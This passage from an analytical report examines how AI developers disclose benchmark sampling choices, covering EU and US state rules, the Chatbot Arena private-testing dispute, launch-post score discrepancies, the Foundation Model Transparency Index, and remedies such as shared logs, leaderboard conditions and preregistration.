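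Article 91 lets the office ask why a company counted refusals as successes or stopped after five attempts, so she goes too far in saying that the office cannot see this kind of evidence. The practical difficulty is knowing which questions to ask and getting comparable answers, and a taxonomy would help with both.

The number of attempts would fit her scheme well, because a company choosing it must weigh the cost of more attempts against the risk of missing a dangerous ability. If the taxonomy had an entry for "attempts before concluding that the model cannot do a task", an official could easily see when a company left it blank, and would have good reason to contact a company that wrote "1" when its rivals wrote "50".

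Other sampling facts fit the taxonomy less well. Martino Lena wants to expose choices that are not purely technical, so a company could say that its temperature and token limit are technical and belong elsewhere. The number of discarded runs is not a value judgement. If the taxonomy required only principles, a company could write that it "balanced statistical precision against cost", which would be true of almost any number of runs.

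A taxonomy would also not make disclosures more accurate, since officials would need the same logs to check an entry. The proposal would work better for sampling if each entry had two parts, a factual answer and the reason for it. An entry might read, "We did five runs and reported all of them. We stopped at five because we had fixed that number in advance." An official could check the first sentence against the logs and judge whether the second makes sense.

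The AI Office is also considering embedded evaluators as a way to see more of the records. These are outsiders with employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over a long period, and the European Commission has invited experts to a workshop on them in January 2027. An evaluator present during testing could see failed and discarded runs as they happened. The workshop will also discuss what these evaluators could publish and when a company could redact it. Those rules will determine whether readers outside the AI Office benefit.

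### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A summary can meet these requirements without mentioning temperature or the number of attempts.

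SB 53 is stronger on false statements. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. In the hypothetical case, the company's "2%" could fall under this ban if the requests concerned biological weapons and the company published the figure. The state's attorney general could sue over it without first questioning the company. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas a fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The ban would also not cover a misleading mathematics score, because it does not concern catastrophic risk.

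A developer can also face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework. If the developer promised in the framework to report the number of runs for every danger test, omitting a number would be a violation. The law does not require that promise, so cautious lawyers have a reason to leave it out.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). It too requires developers to publish safety frameworks. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the attorney general could sue developers for making false statements or failing to submit reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

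The bill that New York's legislature had passed that June was much stronger on sampling disclosure. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, which is impossible without the number of attempts, the settings and the selection rule. Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, which has no such requirement.

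Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could check a reported number of runs against the logs, which readers of a published framework cannot do.

Whether auditors will do so depends on what they have to examine. If they mainly check whether a company followed its own framework, they will check sampling details only where the framework includes a commitment about them. An auditor can test almost nothing in a commitment such as "We evaluate our models rigorously", but can check "We report every complete run" against the logs in an afternoon, provided that the company kept them all.

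## Commercial incentives: what silence gains and what makes disclosure hold

A company that leaves its sampling procedure vague can publish its best run, spend less on testing and keep its methods from rivals. Most readers will not discount the score for this. Some buyers and leaderboards can penalize vagueness, but few have tried.

### What silence is worth

Small differences matter at a launch because rival models often score almost the same. In a table in OpenAI's launch post *GPT‑5.6* (2026), nine models score between 92.0% and 94.6% on GPQA-Diamond, so three extra points would move the last model to first place.

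A company can gain about three points by luck. Suppose it tests ten equally good variants of a model, and each measured score varies around the true one with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. Reporting only that score adds

1.54 × 2 ≈ 3.1 points

to a model that is no better than the other nine. Choosing from two variants adds 1.1 points, and choosing from 27 adds 4.0, so the first few extra tests bring most of the gain. (On GPQA-Diamond the gain would probably be smaller, because current models answer most of its questions correctly every time.)

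Real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points as well, the best of ten measured scores will be about 4.4 points above the average. Half of that is a real improvement, because the company has probably found one of its better variants. The other half is luck and would disappear if the company retested the winner.

Testing a model again costs money and time. The software blogger Simon Willison notes that one evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 cost $19,000 or $26,000, depending on the software around the model. Ten runs would cost a large company very little compared with training the model, but might be too expensive for a small one. Even a large company may not want to delay a launch to do them.

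A full disclosure can also show rivals how a product works, such as how many agents it runs in parallel. But a rival's silence may deter honest reporting most. Suppose two companies' models both have a true score of 80%. One company publishes the average of ten runs and explains its method. The other publishes its best run, 83%, without explanation. A buyer who compares only the scores will prefer the second company's model. Few readers assume that an unexplained score is the best of many runs. If they did, careful companies would hurry to explain theirs.

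### When omission pays

A company that cares only about money gains by omitting a fact when

G > p × L

where G is the gain from the omission, p is the chance that somebody detects and proves it, and L is what the company then loses. The table applies this to a company that would gain $10 million from a misleading score. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Enforcer | Chance of detection | Loss if caught | Expected loss |
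|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | 1% | $0.5 million, from a withdrawn paper | $5,000 |
| Public critic | 10% | $20 million, from lost trust and sales | $2 million |
| Regulator that has not asked about sampling | 2% | $20 million | $0.4 million |
| Regulator that has formally asked for the number of runs | 20% | $100 million | $20 million |

The company is deterred only in the last row, because a formal question makes detection more likely and the company can be fined for a false answer. EU fines for the biggest companies can far exceed $100 million.

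Conferences enforce disclosure poorly, partly because a company loses little if its paper is revoked. The penalty may be large enough for individual authors, since a revoked paper could end a doctoral student's career, but those who break the rules are unlikely to be caught.

The regulator's advantage is also narrower than the table suggests, because the EU Code's reporting rules don't cover most of the scores in a launch post. Public critics and customers have to police those scores, and critics can rarely compare an advertised score with one reported by someone else. In the collection that Reuel and colleagues audited, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party.

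### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and its opponents' strength.

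In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests and found that companies could test several unreleased variants under anonymous names and publish the rating of only one. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. According to the paper's NeurIPS version, Meta then made one model public, in second place.

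Many of the researchers acknowledge that they work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. To measure the benefit of private testing, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

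The site's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. They said any company could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. They had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

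They are right that the ratings are noisy, but a company that picks its best result benefits from the noise. The copies' intervals extend about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and the 17-point gap is 1.1 times the standard error of the difference. At that noise level, choosing the higher of two identical copies would add about 6 points to the reported rating on average, and choosing the highest of 27 would add about 22.

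LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. This estimate is a better guide than the simulation by Singh and colleagues, who say in one place that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Their result also depends on their assumption about how much the variants differ, which LMArena calls arbitrary.

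Even 11 extra points could move a model up two or three places if other models are as closely spaced as the four ranked between the identical copies. New votes would eventually correct the rating, but a company can announce its rank on launch day, before those votes come in.

Singh and colleagues had an unusual opportunity to detect the private variants because the tests took place on a public site, where the researchers collected about 5,800 contests of their own. Outsiders cannot collect such data when a company runs tests on its own servers.

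### Late documents and mixed charts

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, saying it beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the model still had no model card. Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April, about three weeks after launch.

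Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager". Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had gone back on its commitments. Google released a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of breaking a promise it made at an international summit in 2024 to report its models' capabilities and risks publicly. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

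This dispute was mainly about safety tests, but it helps show how much public criticism penalizes nondisclosure, because anyone could see that the model card was missing. As far as the public record shows, the penalty was some bad press and a letter five months after launch. The criticism may not even have prompted the longer technical report, since Google had already said in the card that one would follow general availability.

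Launch posts from 2026 contain more about sampling, but readers have to look carefully. OpenAI's posts for two of its models show how one test can yield very different figures:

| Model and test | Figure in the launch text | Alternative figure | Difference in procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, BrowseComp (web research) | 92.2% | 90.4% | Four agents in parallel, or one |
| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench (analysing compiled software) | 88.0% and 99.2% | None | One attempt, or any success in four |
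| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% | OpenAI's own software around the model, or the test's standard software |

OpenAI's text credits "GPT‑5.6 Sol" with 92.2% on BrowseComp, but its table assigns that score to Sol Ultra, a setting that coordinates four agents. Sol alone scored 90.4%, still ahead of the best rival's 88%. OpenAI disclosed the four agents in a footnote, so a careful reader could work out how the higher score was obtained.

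OpenAI's September launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists BrowseComp scores of 91.5% for the new model and 90.4% for Sol. A reader who remembered the earlier 92.2% as Sol's score would wrongly conclude that the new model was worse.

OpenAI also said in the September post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". This discloses a selection rule, so readers know the scores may be inflated, but they would need the number of effort levels and runs to estimate by how much. If the two highest levels were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, reporting the maximum would add 1.1 points on average.

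For SRE-Bench, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. It clearly labelled both figures and put the single-attempt score in its table. If every task were equally hard and the attempts independent, Sol would have solved about 96% within four attempts. It must therefore have failed repeatedly on the same tasks, which readers can infer only because OpenAI reported both figures.

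The ARC-AGI-3 gap comes from the surrounding software, not from the number of attempts. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, explains that OpenAI's version preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the standard version lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI said in a footnote that its software changed two settings to better match real use, but the footnote did not include the 62.7% score.

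The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize has since promised to publish both kinds of result side by side. The gap soon lost much of its commercial importance. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores above 97%.

### The fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies' disclosure on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from training data to usage policies. In December 2025, the average score fell 17 points to 41, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had changed both the indicators and the companies they scored, so the drop does not show how much company disclosure changed.

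*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only 9 of the earlier indicators unchanged, produced 36 by modifying, splitting or merging others, and added 55 new ones. It also raised the standard for getting credit. For example, a company now has to release its code and prompts to get credit for a reproducible evaluation.

Four companies received scores for the first time: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly 8 points of the 17-point fall. The remaining 9 points reflect the new indicators, the departure of some companies scored in 2024, and any real change in behaviour.

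Some of the change was real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. Of those the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to prepare a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025.

The companies' disclosures about evaluations fit the commercial explanation well. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits.

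None of the 100 indicators specifically covers the number of attempts or the rule for selecting outputs. The index is therefore evidence about companies' general willingness to explain their tests, and a company could score well while saying little about sampling.

### Reasons to disclose more than required

Some companies do disclose a lot. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and the three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on a model has to deal with the model's failures, so it has reason to ask how often the model succeeds on the first attempt. But a correlation across 13 companies is weak evidence that these buyers make companies more transparent, and a company with a less prominent model may have less to hide from rivals.

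Rankings also seem to put some pressure on companies to disclose. Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that these companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. When the researchers sent companies their draft scores and invited responses, the final scores rose by 9.7 points on average. Some of that increase came from correcting the researchers' mistakes, but the increase suggests that a company will often supply a fact when someone asks for it and is about to publish the answer.

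Investors also have an interest in accurate scores, since a lead from picking the best run will not bring in lasting revenue. Large investors can ask for details that a company would not put in a launch post. But they may not insist if the high score raises the value of their shares.

Companies already make some disclosures that weaken their own advertising. Vellum, which sells AI development tools, reports that Anthropic's launch table for Claude Fable 5.1 gave standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for scores on Terminal-Bench-Science. Anthropic's table gave the older Fable 5 a score of 24.7% and OpenAI's gave it 21.4%, but the gap is less than one standard error, so it may not reflect a mistake by either company. OpenAI's launch table for Astra included several tests on which a Claude model did better.

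A high score may also be worth less than companies think. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture for his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert discusses two models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in the same week of February 2026. Their benchmark scores were too close to help people choose between them, and people learned the differences by using the models. If buyers choose this way, G in the deterrence condition shrinks, and companies lose less by being candid.

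### Making disclosure cheaper and silence riskier

#### Automatic logs and shared formats

Software can record the model version, temperature, token limit and output of every attempt as a test runs, so nobody has to reconstruct them on launch day. Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public collection of results, builds on such records. It accepts overall scores and results for individual questions, and converters translate logs from three common testing programs, including Inspect, into the format. Reuel and colleagues favour this approach because evaluators have not widely adopted forms they must fill in by hand.

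This removes the excuse that disclosure takes too long, and it makes omissions easier to spot. But a company could still convert only the log of its best run. To prevent this, an outside service would have to register each run when it starts. A company could still test on a computer not connected to the service, but it would need to hide those runs from its own staff or trust them to keep quiet.

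#### Conditions for leaderboards

Leaderboards can refuse to list a score that lacks documentation, a penalty that is both easy to apply and certain. A company that leaves out the number of runs then loses the publicity it hoped to gain. In the deterrence condition, p is close to 1 for a missing fact and L is at least as large as G.

Singh and colleagues asked Chatbot Arena to publish every variant's result permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. The site has adopted neither proposal. The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let companies test several variants anonymously and withdraw them. But Arena now marks the rating of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants its model listed before general availability must also confirm in writing that the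 tested model is the one it will release.

Collecting new votes is a good remedy for luck because it tests the winner again. Arena could also show the number of private variants beside each rating. Arena ran the tests, so it could report this number accurately without relying on the company's honesty. A label such as "best of 27 variants" would also let readers discount a preliminary rating. Companies that want to keep unreleased models secret could accept this more easily than publication of every result.

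If a leaderboard's rules are strict, companies may take their models to a more lenient one. A popular site can risk stricter rules than a new one, and if several sites adopted the same rules, companies would have fewer places to go.

#### Preregistration

A preregistered evaluation plan, filed with an outside body, should include the number of runs, the settings, the rule for selecting outputs and the condition for stopping. If the plan lists ten runs and the launch post reports five, any reader can see the discrepancy.

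Preregistration works best when the evaluator cannot try the test beforehand. An outside evaluator that receives a model on a known date can file its plan the day before. A developer already has the model, so it could run the test twenty times and then register a plan for a single run with the settings that did best. It could also register several plans and mention only one, unless the outside body holding the plans publishes them all.

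A benchmark's owner can close much of this gap by keeping the questions private and running the test itself, since it can then count every submission. To keep an unreleased model secret, the developer could file a sealed plan that the owner opens at launch. This approach would not help with older benchmarks whose questions are already public.

Without waiting for any of these systems, a large customer can use its purchasing contract to require disclosure of the number of runs and the selection rule, along with access to the logs. It can also treat any score reported without these details as the best of ten runs and subtract the expected gain, about 3 points in the earlier example. A company that had averaged its runs would then lose about 3 points by not saying so.
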